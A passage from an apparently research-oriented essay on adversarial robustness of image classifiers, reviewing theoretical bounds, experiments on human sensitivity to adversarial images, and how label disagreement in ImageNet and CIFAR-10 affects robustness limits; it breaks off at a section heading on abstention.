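Robustness can fail even if the classes do not overlap. Suppose the images are spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, and a flat cut through the centre divides them into two classes. Each class has a tiny volume, and a classifier can label every image correctly. But a typical image is only about 0.016 from the cut, so changing each image by 0.05 can move more than 99% of them to the other side.

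The condition that does suffice is that the classes are far enough apart. Pal and colleagues call a distribution strongly concentrated if each class k has a set S_k such that

- S_k contains at least 1 − δ of the probability of class k, and
- at most γ of the probability of class k lies within 2ε of the sets belonging to the other classes.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. This classifier assigns label k to every image within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set. For example, if a dog photograph lies in the dog set and is more than 2ε from every other set, then after a change of size ε it is still within ε of the dog set and more than ε from the others, so it keeps its label. The proof relies on this separation between the sets, and neither the proof nor the definition uses their volume.

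In general, 2ε cannot be replaced by ε, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better proof could do this. If a dog photograph and a cat photograph are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can turn either one into the image halfway between them. The classifier can give that image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two photographs. For the same reason, if people are robust at radius ε, every dog photograph they classify robustly must be more than 2ε from every such cat photograph, so claiming that people are robust is nearly the same as claiming that the classes are separated.

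An example on the sphere shows how the impossibility theorems can fail to rule out robustness for such a distribution. Images of class 1 surround a point P on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and their distance from P, measured along the surface, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1. Images of class 2 are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. Shafahi and colleagues' lower bound on the risk weakens as the peak density of a class rises. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the bound does not guarantee any positive risk.

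A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.1 from P is quite robust here. An attacker who can move an image by 0.01 succeeds on 10% of class 1 and almost none of class 2, so the robust error is about 5%. If class 1 were instead spread evenly over the same cap of a sphere in 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% of its images would be within 0.01 of the edge. The example is artificial, but it shows that the sphere's geometry allows robust classification for some distributions.

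### Distances between differently labelled images

It seems possible to measure directly whether natural classes are separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four standard datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column gives the distance for the closest such pair in the training set after Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones.

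| Dataset | Radius ε | Closest training pair | Closest test-training pair | Closest training pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance is more than twice the radius, which is the separation a robust classifier needs. Yang and colleagues got this result after removing a few troublesome training images. They removed three of the 73,257 in SVHN, including a picture that appeared twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five. The images they removed from Restricted ImageNet included three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

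"A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness" (Yang et al., 2020) proves that if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and chooses the nearest. The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from the training methods rather than the data.

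The proof depends on the distance between whole classes, meaning all the images the distribution could produce, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even if the full classes come close together, the close images must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

That inference is unsafe in high dimensions. Suppose we label 50,000 CIFAR-sized images of random static "dark" or "bright" by the total of each image's 3,072 numbers, as in Dai and Gifford's example. Any two of these images almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one number, which is about 29 times the usual radius of 8/255. But the totals have a standard deviation of only 16, and changing all the numbers in an image by 8/255 shifts its total by about 95, so an attacker can flip the label of practically every image. Each image has a vast number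 of close neighbours in the other class, but the sample of 50,000 contains none of them.

The experiment with random labels supports the same conclusion. When MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are labelled at random, the closest pair with different labels is still more than 2ε apart, so a classifier that is accurate and robust on those samples exists for the random labels too. The original labels give larger minimum distances, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the classes are well separated. On CIFAR-10, however, the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour hardly depends on the labels: it is 0.479 with the original labels and 0.476 with random ones. Two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if they differ strongly in even one pixel value, and nearly all pairs of different photographs do.

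Later work has sometimes dropped the distinction between samples and classes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) cites the measurements as showing a minimal distance between real-world objects of different classes. Pal and colleagues were more careful when they applied their theorem to the CIFAR-10 test set, noting that the result holds only for a distribution consisting of exactly those images.

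### Objections

One objection is that the argument is circular. Under the error-region definition, people have zero risk because their answers are the true labels. Premise 2 is then unnecessary, and line 3 would hold even for people whose answers changed whenever a pixel did.

Pal and colleagues avoid this by using the corrupted-instance definition. The argument also works under the error-region definition if we compare one annotator with the agreed label. Suppose the annotator disagrees with the agreed label on 1% of images, and that for all but 2% of images, no change within the radius alters either the annotator's answer or the agreed one. If the two agree on an image where neither answer changes, they agree on the whole ball around it, so the annotator's error-region risk is at most 3%. In that case, concentration of measure can't make every error region of 1% expand to cover half of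 all images. Pal and colleagues make a similar point about digits, where people occasionally confuse a badly written 5 with a 6 and yet seem very robust to small changes.

A more practical objection is that a robust classifier can exist even if no one can find it. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that learning an optimally robust classifier might be much harder than showing that one could exist, or even infeasible. Pal and colleagues state that their theorems do not in general provide a way to construct the classifier and are compatible with proofs that finding one can take too much computation. Yang and colleagues cite constructed problems in which robustness requires far more computation or examples than accuracy alone.

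In their own experiments, networks that also trained on the test images resisted attack on at least 99.9% of the test images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Standard networks can therefore represent a robust classifier for those images. But a network given ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, without the test images, resisted attack on about 93% of the training images and only 44% of the test images. The nearest-class classifier in their proof does not solve this problem, because it requires the distance to every image a class could contain.

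If premise 2 is true, people show that robustness is learnable in some sense, because they learned to see from finite experience. But that experience was years of looking at moving scenes with a visual system shaped by evolution, so it does not follow that 50,000 small labelled photographs are enough to learn robustness.

People also do more than map a fixed array of pixels to a label. They move their eyes, look again and sometimes change their minds. Dai and Gifford's room answers part of this objection, because the stored labels define an ordinary classifier however the person arrived at them. The person may also be robust only because they cannot see the change. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests lower visual acuity as one reason why people miss patterns that networks use. This does not damage the argument, because a classifier can ignore fine detail.

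Occasional slips are a more serious problem. Suppose a person presses the wrong key once in 10,000 images, and the computer keeps every answer. The ball around a single CIFAR-10 photograph holds so many images that the person would mislabel an enormous number of them, and an attacker needs only one. With these slips counted, the person in the room would have a robust error of practically 100%. The existence argument must therefore use the answer a person is most likely to give to each image. That rule is fixed, but nobody can observe it in a single trial.

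The remaining weakness is that premise 2 is an empirical claim that is hard to prove. No experiment can show people every image in the ball, so resistance to the images they do see proves only that those attacks failed. Attackers usually search for a network's weak points by calculating how each pixel affects its output, which they can't do for a person. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, consider it exceedingly unlikely that people have adversarial examples like those of networks, but say that strictly speaking nobody knows. Pal and colleagues themselves call human robustness imperfect, citing Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with briefly shown images.

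Certified models can support line 3 without premise 2, because their proofs cover every change within the radius. If a model is certified on 87% of fresh test images, a classifier with a robust error of about 13% exists for images of that kind, whatever people would do. But whether the model should keep the original label still depends on what people see in the altered image.

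## How robust are people when tested?

Researchers test people's resistance to small perturbations by showing them images built to fool neural networks. Some report that these images also fool people and others report that they don't, partly because "fool" can mean several things. Someone might notice a faint texture on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat. The same person might pick the copy altered towards "dog" slightly more than half the time when asked which of two altered copies looks more like a dog. Robust error includes neither result because it counts only changed labels, and the label changes only if the person calls the altered photograph a dog.

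### Briefly flashed images

Elsayed and colleagues built their images to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. They also added a layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does, so the attack wouldn't depend on details people can't see. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 32/255, which is eight times the customary radius for ImageNet and large enough for people to notice the change.

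Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of flickering noise, and pressed one of two buttons. Depending on the session, the choice was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

An altered image might cause mistakes just because it is harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps the amount of change the same but destroys its fit with the picture. People were less accurate with the upright perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and image group. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimates that the upright perturbation raised the error rate by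 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither answer option was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. The perturbation radius was slightly larger here, at 40/255. Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups, so the perturbations did more than obscure the image.

Wichmann and Geirhos object that these conditions are far from ordinary recognition. Participants chose correctly only about 75% of the time to begin with, when guessing would give 50%. The two options were always similar, and the images extended well beyond the centre of vision. They consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect, but don't think the results are evidence that people have adversarial examples.

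Elsayed and colleagues had little data on how people label the images when they have unlimited time. They invited readers to look at the printed images and surveyed 13 participants by email about a spider that people often took for a snake when it was flashed. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Perturbations of this size may therefore change a few labels even without a time limit, although Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some perturbations may simply cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

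### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures. In most of their eight online experiments, which involved about 1,800 people in total, they asked participants to guess those answers. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Participants saw each pattern with the network's label and a randomly chosen label, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. When another group chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

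A participant could count toward that 88% by matching the network on only two patterns out of 48. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of a blindfolded group would have met the same standard. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half.

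Dujmović and colleagues also tested ten of the patterns with four labels each. With random alternatives, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared a colour or shape with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For instance, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could just as well be a table lamp. People were apparently using colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels.

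Even if participants in the guessing tasks had agreed perfectly with the network, that would not show that the images' labels had changed. In the experiment on altered handwritten digits, participants could not choose the original digit, which is presumably what most of them saw. Their average agreement with the network was 16%, against 11% by chance. As Zhou and Firestone point out, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A network has to give its best label in both cases.

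They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered image of a panda. They point out that the perturbation in such images is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. When that happens, people see the original picture, so we learn nothing about how they recognize objects from their resistance to the attack.

### Subtle changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations than Elsayed's group did, with ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they wanted. A participant might see two copies of a picture of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. In other blocks of trials, they were asked which looked more like a truck. Since people's choices depended on the question, they could not simply have been picking the clearer copy.

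The 389 participants in this experiment chose the copy the networks favoured about 56% of the time, averaged over all radii. At 2/255 they did so 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network not used to build the images made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined the choice in some trials and the rest were guesses, it did so in about 4% of trials for people and 71% for the network.

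Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, 396 people compared two copies of the same picture, one with an adversarial perturbation added and the other with the perturbation's mirror image added. In the other, 389 people compared a copy that networks scored as more typical of its class with one scored as less typical.

But when people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. The perturbations shifted people's choices between two nearly identical pictures, mostly without changing what they said the pictures showed, so this effect would add almost nothing to robust error.

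### Changes that move people to another category

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much stronger effects by building their images against adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people altered ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds at the centre of gaze, with no noise afterwards. The participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine kinds of animal, and the researchers corrected the results for random button presses.

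The strongest attacks used a network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. With perturbations at an ℓ2 radius of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed the perturbation at a particular animal, 60% of answers named that animal, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Perturbations of the same size designed to fool a standard network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, limited to the same size, also had almost no effect, and people can still recognize images after random changes this large. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size.

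These are changed labels, but the participants had to pick one of the nine animals, so some of the 90% may have been guesses about a degraded picture. Guessing cannot explain the 60% who named the intended animal. The method also worked on other photographs from the internet, where 55% of answers named the target.

A change of length 30 is large by the standards of robustness research. In a 224 by 224 colour image, it is about five times the longest change allowed by the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Spread evenly, it would change every colour value by about 20/255. It is still much smaller than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130.

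The changed answers count as errors under the corrupted-instance definition, but not under the error-region definition if people agree on the new label.

### Recordings from monkeys

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked neurons instead of answers. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognize objects. Each site picks up the activity of one or more nearby neurons. The procedure was a loop:

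1. Train a network to predict how each site responds to an image.
2. Use the network to find the perturbation that should change a site's response the most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and record the responses.
4. Retrain the network on the recordings, and repeat the next day with new images.

After six days, Guo and colleagues compared the sites with individual units in artificial networks, measuring each change in response relative to the normal variation across photographs. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Even changes of ℓ2 length 1, which people barely notice, had a measurable effect.

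With perturbations of length 10, the altered images made the sites fire about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for the categories of photograph they normally responded to most strongly. The altered images usually did not look like those categories, so a neuron's response can change drastically without a matching change in what the picture shows. But a label depends on many neurons, and the researchers built each perturbation to affect one site. The result is therefore evidence about parts of the visual system, and does not establish how often a whole animal would change its answer.

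Later work supports this, according to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They cite Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) for evidence that images optimized on adversarially trained networks also affect cortical responses in monkeys and other non-human primates, and Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) for the finding that such networks give stronger control over neural responses than standard networks do.

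### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that people have no adversarial examples. Their test case is a photograph of bananas. An attacker can make a standard network call it a crocodile with a change within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no change of that size could make a person do so, and they call this the crocodile conjecture.

They would accept a demonstration in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking directly at the altered image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The method must also work for arbitrary images and target classes. This requirement excludes pictures that are hard to recognize anyway, ambiguous drawings such as the rabbit-duck, and visual illusions, which depend on very particular arrangements of shapes.

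None of the experiments meets all of these conditions.

| Test | Viewing time | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | ℓ∞ 32/255 | More errors than with the inverted perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat or dog | Unlimited | ℓ∞ 32/255 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs of copies | Unlimited | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52% chose the targeted copy, against 50% by chance |
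| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | ℓ2 30 | About 90% left the original class, and 60% named a chosen target |
| Proposed by Wichmann and Geirhos | At least 100–200 ms | ℓ∞ 0.01 | Nobody has shown that people answer "crocodile" |

Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest perturbations are within the ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, but they only shifted people's choices between two copies of a picture. Gaziv and colleagues changed the labels people gave to ordinary photographs under roughly the right viewing conditions, but their perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 30. In an image of that size, the radius permits a length of at most 3.9.

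Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people recognize objects mainly by shape, and that a tiny perturbation cannot move an object's outline much. This is plausible at a radius of 0.01, but larger perturbations seem to interfere with outlines. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up the edges of objects or created new ones. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's preferences between altered images were weakly correlated with the strength of the edges in the perturbations.

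The crocodile conjecture could be true even if people were not very robust. The conjecture is only that an attacker cannot turn every image into any class they choose, whereas an image counts towards robust error if some change within the radius leads to any other label. If small changes could make people mistake a quarter of all spiders for snakes but never a banana for a crocodile, the conjecture would still be true, and people would have a substantial robust error on spiders. The argument from human robustness to the existence of a robust classifier therefore needs more than this conjecture.

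### Nobody can attack a person directly

Attacks on networks rely on the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel value affects the network's output. Gaziv and colleagues built each perturbation in 200 to 2,000 steps, depending on the radius, and recalculated the gradient at every step.

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a person. One could try to estimate it by changing each of the 150,528 numbers in an image separately and asking a person about every version. At two seconds per answer, a single estimate would take about 84 hours. The method would also fail because people give a label rather than a finely graded score, and their answers vary from one viewing to the next.

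Researchers therefore build the images against networks and hope the attack transfers to people. Transfer is unreliable even between networks. The networks that Elsayed and colleagues used to build their images misclassified all of them, but on two other networks the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. People differ from all of these networks far more than the networks differ from one another.

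Measurements of human robustness depend heavily on which network the researchers attack. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people seemed almost perfectly robust at an ℓ2 radius of 30 when the images came from a standard network, but about 90% of their answers changed when the images came from an adversarially trained one. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in the monkey. The effect they measured at a perturbation length of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as their model of the neurons improved. Both groups describe their results as lower bounds on the true sensitivity.

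A fairer comparison is to attack one network and show the images to both people and a second network of the same kind, so that neither is attacked directly. When Gaziv and colleagues did this with adversarially trained networks, the perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy as much as the second network's. This comparison still favours people, because the second network resembles the first much more closely than a person does.

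Elsayed and colleagues saw two possible reasons why their images did not generally fool people with unlimited time. People may be fundamentally more robust, perhaps because the brain, unlike the attacked networks, sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to attacks that can't be found using such networks. Experiments that only test people on attacks made for networks can't easily separate these explanations, because most of these attacks would fail under either one.

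Reznik and colleagues provide evidence that current networks poorly predict where people place the boundaries between categories. They generated 1,008 images, each of which two adversarially trained networks labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels without a time limit. Each of the four networks tested predicted individual answers about half the time. The average across networks had to be half, because exactly one of the two networks matches each answer, but the similar scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time.

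The better test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An attacker who relies on such a network will probably miss many changes that would work on people, and will try others that have no effect.

### What human robustness means at a given radius

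A claim that people are robust should specify the norm, the radius, the image size, the viewing time and the attacks they withstood. When people see animal photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds, their robust error at an ℓ2 radius of 30 is at least about 90%, so human vision does not prove that a robust classifier exists at that radius.

At the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, the known attacks hardly affect the labels people give. Veerabadran and colleagues found few errors even at four times that radius, so the lower bound on people's robust error is close to their ordinary error rate. There is no useful upper bound, because no experiment has searched the ball around a photograph nearly as thoroughly as an attack on a network does. I think people are probably highly robust at 4/255, since their answers are stable under many different attacks.

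Most of the reported figures are also averages over attacks, whereas robust error depends on the most effective attack for each image. If 20 attacks each change people's answers on 5% of images, independently of one another, at least one attack succeeds on 64% of images. Reporting only the 5% average would make people look much more robust than they are.

The most informative next step would be to repeat Guo and colleagues' loop using people's answers instead of neural recordings. Researchers would train a network to predict what people say about altered images, attack that network within a radius of 4/255 or 0.01, show people the resulting images, and retrain the network on their answers. Participants would look directly at each image for at least 200 milliseconds, choose from many labels including "none of these", and rate their confidence. A second group would have unlimited time. Researchers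 would need to show each successful attack repeatedly to new people, because the more attacks they try on an image, the more wrong answers will occur by chance.

The number to report would be the share of images for which at least one attack reliably changed people's most common answer. If that share kept rising as the network improved, people would be less robust than they seem. If it levelled off near their ordinary error rate, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than anyone has now. It still wouldn't be proof, because the network might share none of people's weaknesses that matter.

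## What follows when people disagree about the label?

People disagree about how to label some photographs, even unaltered ones. The labelling oracle gives every image one label or none, but real labels come from particular people answering a particular question. Some of these labels change when researchers ask more people or a different question.

### How ImageNet got its labels

The creators of ImageNet searched the internet for pictures of a class, such as "pier", and asked people whether each picture showed one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the annotators only checked a single proposed label rather than classifying the picture themselves.

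A proposed label can look right until one sees the alternatives. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Many pictures also show several objects, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 images used to test ImageNet models. Six networks proposed labels for each image. The original label stayed if all six agreed with it, so the check would have missed any error they all shared. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed label was present, absent or uncertain. The researchers gave less weight to error-prone raters and chose a cutoff for accepting a label. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images with no label.

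About 29% of the relabelled images had more than one acceptable label. For example, most images originally labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who picked one of the acceptable labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time, apparently because they had learned which acceptable label the labelling procedure favoured.

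Northcutt and colleagues audited several benchmarks in 2021 using confident learning, a method that flags suspicious labels by comparing them with a trained network's predicted probabilities. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), crowd workers then re-annotated images, with five workers per image. This human check is important because confident learning and people flag different labels. Zhang and Evans applied the method to CIFAR-10 and found that, for more than 30% of the flagged images, every human voter had chosen the assigned label.

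For the newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, who relabelled all 50,000 test images with suggestions from models. They report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A second round of checks is still under way.

These percentages depend on rules that the team had to revise as it worked. The annotators had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a reflection counts as the object. At first they labelled every object they could find, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to labelling only objects that people notice at once.

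Sometimes a vote is the wrong way to find the label. One photograph had the label "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". They cite evidence that, for such classes, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. A definition of the label as the "agreed answer of human observers" therefore has to specify which observers, and what they may consult besides the pixels.

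### Fifty votes per picture

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built a dataset called CIFAR-10H by collecting many human labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Each of 2,571 participants labelled 200 images by choosing among the ten classes. They were asked to answer quickly and accurately but had no time limit. Excluding 14 participants who failed attention checks left 511,400 labels, between 47 and 63 per image. Most of the uncertainty was in about 30% of the images.

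With this many votes, the oracle's answer becomes a distribution, usually written η(x), which gives the share of people who choose each class. Getting a single true label from it requires a rule. Suppose that 60% of people call a picture a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a deer:

- If the most frequent answer wins, the picture is a cat, and a classifier that answers "dog" is wrong.
- If a label needs 70% agreement, the picture has no label, and the classifier's answer does not count.
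- If every label with at least 25% of the votes is acceptable, "dog" is correct.

The same answer to the same picture is therefore inside the error region under one rule and outside it under the others.

Peterson and colleagues avoided choosing a rule by training networks on the vote shares. Against a simple one-step attack, this raised accuracy for five of eight network designs, in one case from 17% to 29%, and lowered it for two. Against a stronger attack that adjusts the image repeatedly, accuracy was 1% with the vote shares and 0% with ordinary labels. Training on the vote shares made the networks harder to attack but barely reduced their robust error.

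### Label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans turn the votes on an image into a single score that measures how far they depart from the assigned label:

label uncertainty = 1 − η(assigned label) + the largest η of any other label

| Votes for the assigned label | Votes for the most popular other label | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
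| 10% | 90% | 1.8 |

In the second row, the picture is ambiguous, but the assigned label has twice as many votes as the next most popular one. The last row is probably a labelling error, since nine in ten people agreed on a different label. The score exceeds 1 whenever another label is more popular than the assigned one. It is the same whether votes are split evenly between two classes or spread evenly over all ten. It is also imprecise for a single ambiguous image. With 51 votes, a score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.13.

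More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, which for an image with 51 votes means that at most four people rejected the assigned label. The average score is also below 0.1. Because the score is never smaller than the share of people who reject the label, fewer than 10% of an image's votes go against its label on average.

The number of very uncertain images is less clear. Zhang and Evans write that about 2% of the images score above 0.7, but also that some 400 of the 10,000, or 4%, score above 1.2. These figures can't both be right, because every image that scores above 1.2 also scores above 0.7.

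### Why the least expansive errors are unrealistic

The theorem about error regions does not use the labels, so its limit on robustness also covers classifiers no one would train. Zhang and Evans illustrate this with two classes.

Each class is a bell-shaped cluster of points, and the true boundary lies halfway between the two centres. Zhang and Evans prove that, for ℓ2 changes, the error region that expands least lies behind a flat cut on the far side of one cluster. A classifier with this error region would get the easiest points wrong, those furthest from the other class, and get everything near the boundary right.

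Suppose the centres are at −1.5 and 1.5 on a line, each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of points. The least expansive error region is everything below −2.78. An attacker who can move each point by up to 1 can get 19.5% of points into this region. A more natural mistake is to put the boundary slightly off, at 0.375 instead of 0. The error is still 5%, but the attacker now succeeds on 37.5% of points. The theorem correctly limits robustness to 80.5%, but this classifier reaches only 62.5%.

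The difference depends on how many points lie near the boundary. If the centres are at −3 and 3, a misplaced boundary with 5% error lets the attacker succeed on 20.6% of points, barely above the minimum of 19.5%. The example shows that labels can matter a great deal, but we need measurements to know how much they matter for photographs.

### New limits for CIFAR-10

Zhang and Evans add a condition to the search for the least expansive error region E:

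minimize μ(E_ε), subject to μ(E) ≥ α and average label uncertainty of E ≥ γ

With γ = 0, this is the original problem. They prove that one minus the minimum is the greatest robustness among classifiers whose ordinary error is at least α and whose errors have an average label uncertainty of at least γ. The proof is the same as before, except that every error region must also meet the new condition.

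They set γ to 0.17 after examining the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The average label uncertainty of these models' errors was between 0.17 and 0.23. To estimate the limit, they adapted a method from Mahloujifar and colleagues:

1. Divide the 10,000 images with votes into two halves.
2. In the first half, consider boxes (for ℓ∞) or balls (for ℓ2) of various sizes around each image. Discard those whose images have an average label uncertainty below 0.17.
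3. Keep the box or ball that takes in the fewest additional images when expanded by ε. Add more pieces in the same way, usually five or ten in total, until the region contains a share α of the images.
4. Expand the region by ε and count how many images from the second half fall outside it. Their share is the estimated limit on robustness.

The small number of pieces matters because thousands of tiny boxes could each contain a single image. Photographs in a sample are so far apart that expanding those boxes by 8/255 would take in almost no other images.

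The table shows the estimated limits when α is 5%.

| Norm and radius | Limit ignoring label uncertainty | Limit with γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual radii of 8/255 and 0.5, the votes lower the limit by less than two percentage points. At 8/255, the 1.4-point difference is not much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 1.0 for the estimate with votes.

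Zhang and Evans emphasize a larger difference at an ordinary error of 8%, about that of the best robust model at the time. At that error, for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, accounting for uncertain labels lowers the limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The model's robust accuracy was 66%, 34 points short of perfect. On these figures, ordinary mistakes account for 8 of those points, concentration of measure for 2 and uncertain labels for about 8, which leaves about 16 unexplained.

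They conclude that images with uncertain labels may explain the weakness of current models better than concentration of measure does. The figures at 8% error support this, but at 5% error and the same radius, concentration lowers the limit by about 3 points and uncertain labels by only 1.4. I would not rely much on the split between the two causes at either error level.

### Does the limit apply to every classifier?

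The new limit applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on images with sufficiently uncertain labels. Zhang and Evans observed that current models meet this condition but did not prove that classifiers must. Every RobustBench model they examined met it, and in the networks they trained, the average label uncertainty of the misclassified images rose as accuracy improved.

A future model could avoid the limit by predicting the assigned labels of ambiguous images unusually well. Even when there may be no good reason for a label, a model can learn patterns in how a labelling procedure assigns labels. The networks that matched so many of ImageNet's "desktop computer" labels did something like this.

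People are not an exception to these limits. A classifier that always gives the label most people chose departs from the assigned label only where another label has at least as many votes, so its errors have an average label uncertainty of at least 1. But if only about 2% of images have a label uncertainty above 0.7, this classifier's error is at most about 2%, and the limits for 5% and 8% error do not apply to it.

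This case also shows that the calculation measures errors against the labels that came with CIFAR-10. If 90% of voters call an image a frog but its assigned label is "cat", a model that classifies it as a frog is counted as wrong. The error region in the experiments therefore differs somewhat from the region where a model disagrees with people.

In most of the models' errors, the assigned label was also the most popular vote. If the average label uncertainty of a model's errors is at most 0.23, no more than 23% of them can have an uncertainty of 1 or higher, so the assigned label matches the most popular vote in at least 77%.

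The estimates are also not proven ceilings. The search chooses the best piece at each step, so it can miss a region that expands less, and the true limit would then be higher. Zhang and Evans prove that the estimate approaches the right value as the numbers of images and pieces grow, but only up to an error in γ of δ/α, where δ is the average error in the vote shares, summed over the ten classes. If δ is 0.01 and α is 5%, γ could be off by 0.2, which is more than the 0.17 they chose.

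### Letting the classifier abstain

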